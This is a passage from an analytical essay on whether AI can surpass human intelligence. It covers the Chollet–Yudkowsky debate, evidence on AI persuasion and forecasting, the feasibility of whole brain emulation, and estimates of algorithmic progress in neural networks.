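Chollet's essay mostly concerns how the environment shapes intelligence. He argued that intelligence belongs to a whole situation, including a body, a culture and a supply of problems, and that improving the brain alone cannot raise it much. He wrote that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. A clever person 10,000 years ago had no writing and few intellectual challenges, so could not have done what a clever person does today. People now do most of their thinking with the help of books, computers and other people, so on his view the environment limits intelligence more than the brain does.

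Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concluded that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for particular problems, as the human brain is for the problem of being human. Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of the theorem's "possible problems" come from worlds without any pattern. In the actual world, the future resembles the past in many ways, and some methods exploit more of these resemblances than others. For example, humans can operate on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, and octopuses can't.

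Yudkowsky replied more generally that Chollet's arguments would rule out things that have already happened. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and humans still became far more capable than chimpanzees. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that became far stronger than any human at Go after three days of playing against itself. It learned from no human games and needed none of the knowledge that human players had built up over many generations.

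The example shows that a culture's accumulated skill is not always a limit, but Go is an unusually favourable case because the program could play millions of games and always knew for certain who had won. Someone who wants to cure a disease has to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky saw that an opponent might sharply distinguish such problems from Go, and replied that nobody had justified the distinction. He was right that needing some experience doesn't imply needing a great deal, but the amount still has to be determined for each field, and in some fields it may be large.

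The disagreement is less about AI+ than about the intelligence explosion, which depends on the amplification premise. Chollet expected machines to surpass individuals. He wrote that "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI", and denied only that such an AI could then build a better one by itself. If the best human and a machine both depend on the same libraries, laboratories and colleagues, that is no reason to expect them to be equally capable.

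Chollet has since come closer to claiming that there is a ceiling near humans. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills. He later compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, because efficiency has an upper bound and gains become marginal near it. He thought the cleverest humans were close to the bound but not at it, and he expected machines to have large advantages in speed and memory. As with Hutter's measure, the bound plausibly exists, but the room above humans depends on how far below it they are, which nobody has yet measured.

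### Tasks whose outcomes depend on chance

The most directly testable claim is about particular tasks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real tasks resemble chess, where human limitations leave machines a lot of room to do better. They think that in many other tasks, much of the error is unavoidable and people are already close to the minimum. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates limits on computation from limits on knowledge and limits intrinsic to the task. More computing power helps with the first kind, but it cannot supply facts nobody has collected or remove chance.

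Narayanan and Kapoor named two areas in which to test this. In a passage of the essay that a reader quotes on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams of humans with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

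An example from Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet shows how such a limit works and how people can be wrong about it. If a coin comes up heads 73% of the time and every toss is independent, someone who always guesses heads will be right 73% of the time, and no intelligence can do better. A different coin might repeat the sequence heads, tails, tails. An observer who only counts frequencies will conclude that heads has a probability of one in three and that the rest is chance. That observer has mistaken a limit on their own understanding for a limit in the world, because someone who notices the pattern can predict every toss.

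When performance stops improving, that is poor evidence that no better performance is possible. Human forecasters of politics may have stopped improving because political events are random, or because they miss patterns that something else could find.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a more general reason to doubt that AI will surpass people. They think people are so good at using tools that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from a group of AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". The comparison with assisted people is the wrong one for the extension premise, because by Chalmers's baseline a person who used AI to become more intelligent than any unaided human would already be an example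 of AI+.

### The evidence on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told the participants which they were talking to. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those after a chat about a neutral subject.

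The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a three-week persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
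|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement of about one point was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two experiments, the best human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9.

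The AI moved people considerably further than about ten points, which the human results alone might have suggested was the limit of persuasion. Among humans, champion debaters did only slightly better than tournament winners, and intensive coaching added little.

The researchers also found that most of the AI's advantage came from writing more and faster, not from better judgement about what to say. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, while their accuracy mattered little. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12.

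The AI's lead came mostly from writing more in less time, so these experiments are weak evidence of greater intelligence by Chalmers's standard. The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and experts allowed to use ready-made answers might have narrowed the gap without thinking any better. The experiments are much stronger evidence about the task, since they show that trained humans were not near the limit of what a short text conversation can achieve.

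These results may not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because agreeing with a policy proposal is not acting against one's own interest. The fourth experiment came closer to testing such action, because participants could give up money by donating any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group after talking to the AI, and 6.6 pence more after talking to professional canvassers. But many people are glad to help a children's charity, and a pound is very little to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the stakes as low and say that results may differ for votes or large donations.

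The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after four and a half months. The results are strong evidence against the general claim that skilled humans are near the limit of persuasion, but Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction is still untested.

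### The evidence on forecasting

Forecasting is a better candidate for a ceiling, because one can state exactly how chance limits it. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability that someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

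q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

No forecaster can remove the first term, which is 0.21 for an event with a true probability of 70%. A forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 50% can expect 0.25. A perfect forecaster would improve on the one who says 60% by only 0.01, and it would take many questions to tell the two apart.

However, q depends on what information is available. An election that seems like a coin toss to a newspaper reader may be much more predictable for someone who can analyse every local poll and economic report. The formula shows that a ceiling exists for a given body of information, but not whether humans have made the best use of the information they have.

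The forecasting platform Metaculus lets AI systems compete with people on questions that nobody can yet answer, so a system cannot have seen the answers in its training data. In the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants. In a separate Metaculus series comparing AI systems with a team of professional forecasters, the professionals still won clearly in the second quarter of 2025.

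Both results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about trained humans and especially teams. But both come from systems that are more than a year old, so they do not show where progress ends. The LessWrong post *AI Is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The 2025 results do not show that the forecasting prediction has been falsified, and the claim that it soon will be is a prediction.

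A tie between AI and the best human teams would also not show that AI had failed to pass human level. Teams that pool their estimates usually do better than nearly all of their members, so a system that matched the best team might already be better than every individual forecaster. Because chance affects the outcomes so much, that lead might be only a few thousandths of a Brier point and still be most of the improvement possible.

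## Whether brain emulation can be extended

Intelligence far above the human level may be possible, but Chalmers doubted that brain emulation alone would produce it. Whether he was right depends on what engineers could change once they had a faithful emulation.

### How an emulation would work

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe work that combines recordings of a living brain, a map of its structure and a computer model. In order, the steps are:

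1. **Record.** While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons, for example with proteins that glow when a cell is active. They can also switch single neurons on with light and see which others respond.
2. **Scan.** After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
3. **Reconstruct the wiring.** Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
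4. **Fit a model of each cell.** Modellers choose equations for the neurons and for the synapses, the junctions between them. They then adjust the numbers in the equations until the simulated cells behave like the recorded ones.
5. **Simulate.** A computer works out the state of every neuron from the states a moment earlier, and repeats this many times per simulated second. A real or simulated body supplies the senses and carries out the movements.

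One of the simplest cell models treats a neuron as a leaky container that fills with electric charge. At each step of length Δt, its voltage V changes according to

V(t + Δt) = V(t) + (Δt/τ) × (V₀ − V(t) + R × I(t))

Here I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the cell's resistance, V₀ is its resting voltage and τ determines how fast the voltage returns to that level. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and calculate the currents through its membrane.

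Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the goal as software so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original brain, made by copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". An emulation that meets this goal performs only about as well as the original brain. Suppose a person solves 70% of the problems in a long test, and a rough emulation gets a different result from that person on 20% of them. Its score must lie between 50% and 90%, and is probably near the bottom of that range, since damage to a brain loses more correct answers than it adds. If a better scan reduces the disagreement to 5%, the score must lie between 65% and 75%, and at 0.1% it must lie between 69.9% and 70.1%. Greater fidelity brings the score closer to 70%, and a copy that scored 80% would be less faithful because it would differ from the person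 on at least 10% of the problems.

### Wiring maps and working models

A wiring map becomes a model only when someone adds equations for the cells and synapses, and even then the model may not be an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

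By September 2025, researchers had complete wiring maps of a few very small brains and working models of parts of what those brains do.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Examples of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for several animals | 136 neurons driving a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | Mostly single circuits |
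| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly corrected | Part of the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully corrected | Tests of computer hardware at close to human scale, without a real wiring map |

The best evidence that wiring alone can explain a good deal comes from a model of the fly brain built by Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues. It has more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used the leaky-container equation, took the strength of each connection from the map and labelled each neuron as exciting or inhibiting others. They fitted only the overall strength of a synapse, setting it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron for feeding fire at about 80%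 of its maximum rate. The model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, mainly about feeding and grooming. This is impressive for a model in which neurons are silent until something stimulates them and chemical signals have almost no effect beyond exciting or inhibiting the next cell. But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to stimulation, so the result is weak evidence that wiring alone can explain learning or reasoning.

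Research on the worm C. elegans suggests that a wiring diagram alone may not be enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but no model yet reproduces everything it does. The 136-neuron model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards an attractive chemical. In a separate experiment on living worms, researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

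In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) is sceptical of brain emulation largely because a connectome omits hormones and neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond. In the worm, they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can also quickly put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations, probably without altering the wiring. Emulation appealed to its supporters because they could copy the brain without understanding it, and because its wiring seemed to be the right level of detail. If finer details matter, engineers will need far more data and a much better understanding of which details to keep. In the extreme case they would need to copy every molecule, which Mandelbaum considers unfeasible even in the medium to long term.

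The worm experiment supports Mandelbaum's view of the chemistry, while the fly model suggests that some behaviour can be reproduced without most of it. Neither result shows how much detail is needed to emulate human reasoning. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider this an open question, and want to answer it by collecting complete data on structure, chemistry and activity from the same small animals.

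Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. No foreseeable technology will record all 70 million of the mouse's neurons at once, so modellers will have to infer what most of them do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Reconstruction is also expensive, although the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing the neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

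In a 2014 paper that Mandelbaum cites, Sandberg gave emulation an even chance of arriving by 2064. Chalmers was more cautious, and thought scientists would probably be able to simulate individual cells very well by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for the rest of the brain's internal structure and a third for its interactions with a body and surroundings. On either timetable, machine learning could easily reach human level first, and Chalmers's extension premise would then not depend on emulation.

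### Faster copies, more copies and better originals

If someone builds a faithful human emulation, engineers can make it faster or copy it, but neither change improves the quality of its thought. They can make it faster without knowing any neuroscience, by running it on better computers. Copying it requires only more computers and a way to organise the work.

Suppose a laboratory runs an exact emulation of a medical researcher at 100 times normal speed, and the emulation needs as much rest, in its own time, as the original did. One of the researcher's projects would take the original ten years, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments that can't be sped up. The emulation would do the thinking in about 33 days but still wait a year for the experiments, so it would finish the project in about 1.09 years, roughly nine times faster than the original. In pure mathematics,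 where there is nothing to wait for, a forty-year career would take less than five months.

If the laboratory runs 1,000 copies at the same speed, together they can do 100,000 years of thinking in a calendar year. On the original project, they can save at most the 33 days of thinking, because the year of waiting remains. They are much more useful working on 1,000 different projects, provided there are enough laboratories to run the experiments.

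The researcher's own limits have not changed. If a single attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, and the copies make independent attempts, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

But if the solution requires an idea that the emulated person would never have, no number of copies will find it. The copies' attempts would also not be fully independent. They all start with the same education, habits and blind spots, so a thousand copies would explore fewer possibilities than a thousand different researchers. If the simulation involves no randomness, copies that receive identical input will do exactly the same thing.

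Running a human brain emulation faster, or running many copies of it, would take a great deal of hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ calculations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A human brain has roughly 1,200 times as many neurons. If each neuron needed the same computation and memory, one emulation would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second and enough memory to fill several thousand of the leading chips of 2025. Running it 100 times faster would take 100 times as many calculations per second but no more memory, while running 1,000 copies would take 1,000 times as much of both. Speed may still be harder to achieve, because the main hardware bottlenecks for large brain simulations are memory and the connections between chips, and signals between chips would have to arrive 100 times sooner.

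Mandelbaum doubts that the copies would do any research. On one theory, consciousness depends on the brain's biology, so software might have none. He claims only that nobody has ruled this theory out. He also suggests that wanting something may require feeling something, in which case an emulation without feelings might have no motives, and nobody would know how to direct it. But this objection is about whether emulation can succeed, not whether it can be extended. If the original worked hard and the copy sits idle, the emulation has failed, because the copy does not behave like the original. If the copy does work hard, its intelligence by Chalmers's behavioural standard is the same whether or not it feels anything.

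Choosing whom to copy affects quality. It requires no understanding of the brain, only a way to recognise exceptional ability and a suitable person who has agreed to the procedure. With current methods, that procedure means scanning the brain after death. A laboratory that first copied an average person could go on to copy the most intelligent person available. That would go nearly all the way from human-level AI to AI+, but would not reach it, because the copy would only equal the original. A team of emulated specialists might achieve more than any one person, as teams of living specialists do. Once the most intelligent person had been copied, even a slight improvement in quality would produce AI+.

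The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that such improvements might come more easily after the first emulation than before it. He modelled progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. If recalcitrance halves and effort stays the same, progress is twice as fast. As Thorstad reports the argument, recalcitrance might be high until engineers get the first emulation working, and then fall. They might then simplify the simulated neurons so that the emulation runs faster, or emulate other people to get a wider range of workers.

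Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, as they often do with a new technology. But he replies that Bostrom gives no reason to think they would be fast, powerful and sustained enough to lead to superintelligence, and that Bostrom himself concedes that diminishing returns may soon set in. Like Thorstad's other criticisms, this counts more against superintelligence than against AI+, because a short period of early gains would be enough for AI+ if they were the right kind. But simplifying the neurons makes emulations faster, and emulating other people makes them more numerous and varied, without raising the quality of any individual emulation above that of the best human.

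### Changing the copy

To surpass the best human, engineers would have to edit the emulation. They could strengthen some connections, change the simulated chemistry or add neurons, without the limits that a skull and blood supply place on a living brain. Such edits could improve the quality of thought, but engineers would have to find the right ones.

One way to find a change that improves an emulation is trial and error. Engineers could make 1,000 copies of a brilliant mathematician, change each copy slightly, test them all and keep the best. Emulation is well suited to this because every copy starts out the same, harmful changes are easy to undo, and at 100 times normal speed a year of tests takes less than four days. The engineers would not need to know why the best change worked, but they would need a test hard enough to measure improvement beyond the best human, and at least one change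 would have to produce that improvement.

Finding that change may be difficult. A human brain has about a hundred trillion synapses, so changing one at random would make no measurable difference, and changing many at random would probably do harm. In the BAAIWorm model, removing the simulated synapses disrupted activity throughout the network and impaired forward movement. That experiment tested damage, not enhancement, but it fits the general expectation that a working brain is easier to break than to improve. Broader changes, such as raising the level of one neuromodulator, resemble what drugs already do, and existing stimulants improve healthy people's thinking only modestly.

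Adding neurons looks more promising, because evolution could not do it freely. The new cells would help only if the emulation could learn to use them, so it would have to reproduce how connections grow and are pruned, as well as the connections present at the scan. Current whole-brain models are far from doing this. But researchers could test the idea long before anyone emulates a person, by enlarging the memory centre of an emulated fly. If the emulation then learned better than any real fly, that would be the first direct evidence that emulation can be extended. Many people would object to running thousands of altered copies of a human being to see which ones fail. If moral objections alone stopped the work, they would count as a defeater.

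The alternative to trial and error is to understand the brain well enough to design an improvement. Aleksander thought this would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied, in part, that the theory "could come later once one can experiment easily with the emulation". On this view, researchers could build an emulation without understanding it, then learn enough from experiments on it to improve it.

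The fly model provides some small-scale evidence that researchers can learn how a brain works by experimenting on an emulation of it. They can silence a simulated neuron and see whether the neurons that control feeding still respond, then check the prediction by silencing the same neuron in living flies. In this way Shiu's team found that a little-known group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. The model was useful even though nobody had complete knowledge of the fly's brain beforehand. The worm's wiring map led to understanding much more slowly, but researchers cannot run experiments on a map.

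Even a faithful emulation would not show researchers how it works. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and finding out what one group of cells does is far easier than finding out what makes one person a better mathematician than another. Different settings of a model can also produce the same overall activity, so a model that matches recordings of a brain may not work the way the brain does. Experiments on such a model would mislead researchers about the brain.

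Even so, Aleksander's requirement is too strong. Plant breeders improved crops for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, and an engineer who understood only how the brain holds several ideas at once might be able to enlarge that capacity without changing anything else. Such partial knowledge could be enough to take a copy of the best human slightly beyond human level. It might also be easier to use in designing another kind of AI. In that case, studying emulations would contribute to progress, but people would extend the other kind of AI instead of the emulations.

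## Whether an opaque neural network can be improved without being understood

To make an emulated brain more intelligent, engineers have to find out which of its connections to change. A laboratory that had trained a human-level neural network with a trillion weights would seem to have the same problem. A mechanic can make an engine more powerful by replacing the part that limits its power, but the network has no separate part that does the reasoning. Each skill depends on many weights, and each weight contributes to many skills, so random changes are no more likely to help than they are in a brain.

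Training makes the objection stronger because it has already adjusted every weight many times to reduce the error, so most of the helpful small changes have been made. The engineers also have no theory of why their recipe produced this much intelligence, so they can't calculate which other recipe would produce more. If these are the only considerations, a human-level network could be a dead end, just as Chalmers thought a brain emulation might be.

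The finished weights and the training recipe need separate answers, because people wrote only the recipe.

### Improving a finished network

The simplest way to improve a trained network is to run it faster, either on better chips or by rounding its weights to fewer digits. This adds only speed, and rounding usually makes the answers slightly worse.

Test-time compute, the computing power a finished model uses while working on a problem, can also improve its answers. A typical language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each word or part of a word it writes. If it writes out intermediate steps before answering, it does more calculation in total, and the later steps can build on the earlier ones. A model may therefore get a problem wrong when it answers immediately but solve it after writing ten pages of working, with no change to its weights.

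Engineers can also let a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tried this on real software faults. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of the faults, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The researchers relied on the benchmark's own tests to identify the successes. On problems without a verifier, meaning anything that checks an answer independently of the model, they had to choose answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored them. Those methods stopped improving the results after several hundred attempts.

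More recent systems include reasoning models, which are language models further trained to write out long chains of working before they answer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more computing power in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Each answer is substantially more expensive, however. The estimate also doesn't separate the effect of longer working from that of the extra training, which changed the models' weights.

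Tools improve results where a network lacks facts or can't calculate exactly. A model that can search a library and run its own programs will correctly answer many questions it would otherwise get wrong. Tools help less when the difficulty is choosing the right question or judging which results are reliable.

Further training answers the objection more directly. A network's owners do not need to know which weights to change, because the training procedure uses examples or a score to calculate which way to adjust each one. They can resume training the finished network with new material, which can improve the quality of its thought. However, training on one skill can weaken others, and the network stays the same size. The objection is right that further training on the same material produces smaller and smaller improvements, so the owners need examples or scores that contain something new.

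Engineers could in principle train a brain emulation in this way too, if its equations allowed the same calculation. The copied brain would then be the starting point for machine learning. The two methods therefore differ more in whether engineers have a procedure for improving the product without understanding it than in how well anyone understands it.

Editing weights directly is much more limited. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a way to change single facts, so that a model would, for example, treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. They traced which layers mattered most when the model recalled a fact, then altered weights there. But Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this tracing was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit, so engineers could change a fact without having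 found where the network stored it. Replacing a fact is also very different from improving reasoning, and nobody has published a manual edit that makes a leading model generally more intelligent.

### Improving the recipe by trial

Most progress has come from training new networks with better recipes. A typical search for an improvement goes like this:

1. Researchers train a small network with the current recipe and measure its error on text that it has not seen.
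2. They change one thing, such as the function that each unit applies, and train another small network with the same amount of computation.
3. If the error falls, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes to see whether the gain lasts.
4. They combine the changes that still help, and use the new recipe for a large network.

Researchers can improve a neural network without explaining why a change works. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tested several new functions for use inside language models and found that some reduced the error. He offered no explanation and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". One of his functions, SwiGLU, is now standard in many language models.

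Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from such changes by removing them from a small modern network. A gain of 2× means that a change lets the network reach the same error with half the computation. Changes to the functions inside units and to the way a network represents word order brought small gains. Better ways of adjusting the weights and of keeping the numbers inside the network within a stable range brought larger gains, though each was still less than 2×. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the gain from replacing an older architecture, gave a predicted total of 21.7×, but the changes together achieved only 7.9×.

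This record shows that people can produce a better network without understanding the existing one, but not how long they can keep doing so. Small, overlapping gains could easily run out, so it matters how fast recipes have improved overall and where the improvement came from.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress, the improvement of recipes, by how much the computation needed to train a network to a given level of performance falls each year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed fell by a factor of nearly three each year and about 22,000 overall. It is hard to separate the effect of better recipes from that of greater computing power with this method, because both grew together. According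 to Gundlach and colleagues, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated progress about ten times smaller.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as follows:

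C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the recipe. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that shared a recipe, using three generations of Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better recipes was worth as much as multiplying the computation by

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

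The answer depends heavily on k. The second generation of Llama models alone gives an estimate of 4 and the third gives 20, while the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. A value of 1 would mean no progress in recipes. On the central estimate, better recipes would add about 0.3 points of capability a year even if computing power stayed the same. That is just over half of the frontier's total rise of about 0.55 points a year, which is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

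MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training computation, and finds an annual improvement of 16 to 60 times. This includes gains from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The figure may overstate the gains from better recipes. Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, or trained them on text that contained the answers. Many later models also use more computation for each answer, which a count of training computation leaves out.

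| Estimate | Models or method | Annual fall in computation for equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models on a common scale | 6× (range 1–50×) |
| MIRI (2025) | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Experiments extrapolated over 2012–2023 | 2.1× |

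Some of these figures measure different things. "Catch-up" progress reduces the resources needed to reach a level already reached, and a smaller model can do that partly by training on a larger one's answers. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way. The extension premise requires a level that no system has reached, so the MIRI figure is the least relevant to it.

There is also disagreement about what has improved. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that progress has been very fast, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that most of the progress might come from better data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) separates the effects of model design and data by comparing designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and data sets from OpenWebText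 to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText, from 2019, contained about nine billion word pieces from pages that Reddit users had recommended. UltraFineWeb draws on the whole internet, and its makers trained a program to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that better data accounted for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious about the role of data, partly because most of the older web collections in one large comparison were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. This disagreement matters little to whether machine learning is extendible, since the data are part of the recipe. If data matter most, the objection from opacity is slightly weaker, because people can read training text in a way they can't read weights.

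### Gains that appear only in large networks

Searching for improvements in small networks works only if the improvements carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the changes they tested gave about the same proportional gain at every size. Two others helped far more at large scale and seem to account for most of the progress.

The more important of the two changes was a new architecture, the transformer. Before 2017, the leading language models were often LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size. A transformer can draw directly on every earlier word within its range. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² calculations, in line with the trend among notable models in 2023, the transformer's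 advantage was about 352×. The other change, a better division of computation between larger networks and more data, contributed 3.7×. Everything else together contributed 2.6×, for a total gain of about 3,360×. Counted in doublings, the two large changes made up 88% of the progress. With about a millionth of the computation, the total gain might have been only 20×.

The extrapolation is long, because the largest networks in these experiments had 29 million weights. LSTMs might also do better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned transformers. But the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by a quarter in either direction.

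Opacity may make the search for improvements much more expensive. An idea that greatly improves a large network may do little for a small one, or even make it worse. Without a theory that predicts which ideas will improve with size, researchers have to pay for larger trials, and can afford only a few. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviews past advances and reaches a similar conclusion. The largest advances needed a great deal of computation to develop and test, and researchers could not simply scale them up from small versions.

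The appendix of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows with a simple formula how such a dependence could hold progress back. If A is the quality of the available algorithms and T the training computation, researchers usually assume that capability is A × T. In the extreme alternative, it is

C = min(A, T) × T

With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A to 200 changes nothing, because there is too little computation to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400. In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was the main bottleneck to human-level AI and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide. Under this formula, the bottleneck can shift between software and hardware.

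The same appendix offers another explanation for the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large networks because their computing budgets were growing and they were looking for such algorithms. If budgets stopped growing, they might look for and find other kinds of improvements. This can't be tested against the historical record, because budgets grew throughout the period.

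Measured rates of past progress also depend on the baseline. One common improvement, called a mixture of experts, uses only part of a network for each word and is worth about 2×. In a series of ever larger transformers with this improvement, the advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. A forecaster could therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress even if no recipe became better than the current one. The extension premise requires improvement over the recipe that produces human-level AI, so a high average rate of progress since 2012 supports it less than it seems to.

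Chalmers described the ordinary extension of a method as hill-climbing, which fits small changes to an existing method. Replacing LSTMs with transformers was closer to a leap, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may again depend on rare new architectures. A premise that allows decades for the next step could still be true if such discoveries are far apart, but there is no guarantee of another one.

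### Faults that nobody can locate

When an ordinary program has a fault, a programmer can often find the line responsible and correct it without affecting anything else. When a neural network makes a certain kind of mistake, its developers usually add training examples and hope the mistake goes away. It may disappear from the cases they test but remain in similar ones.

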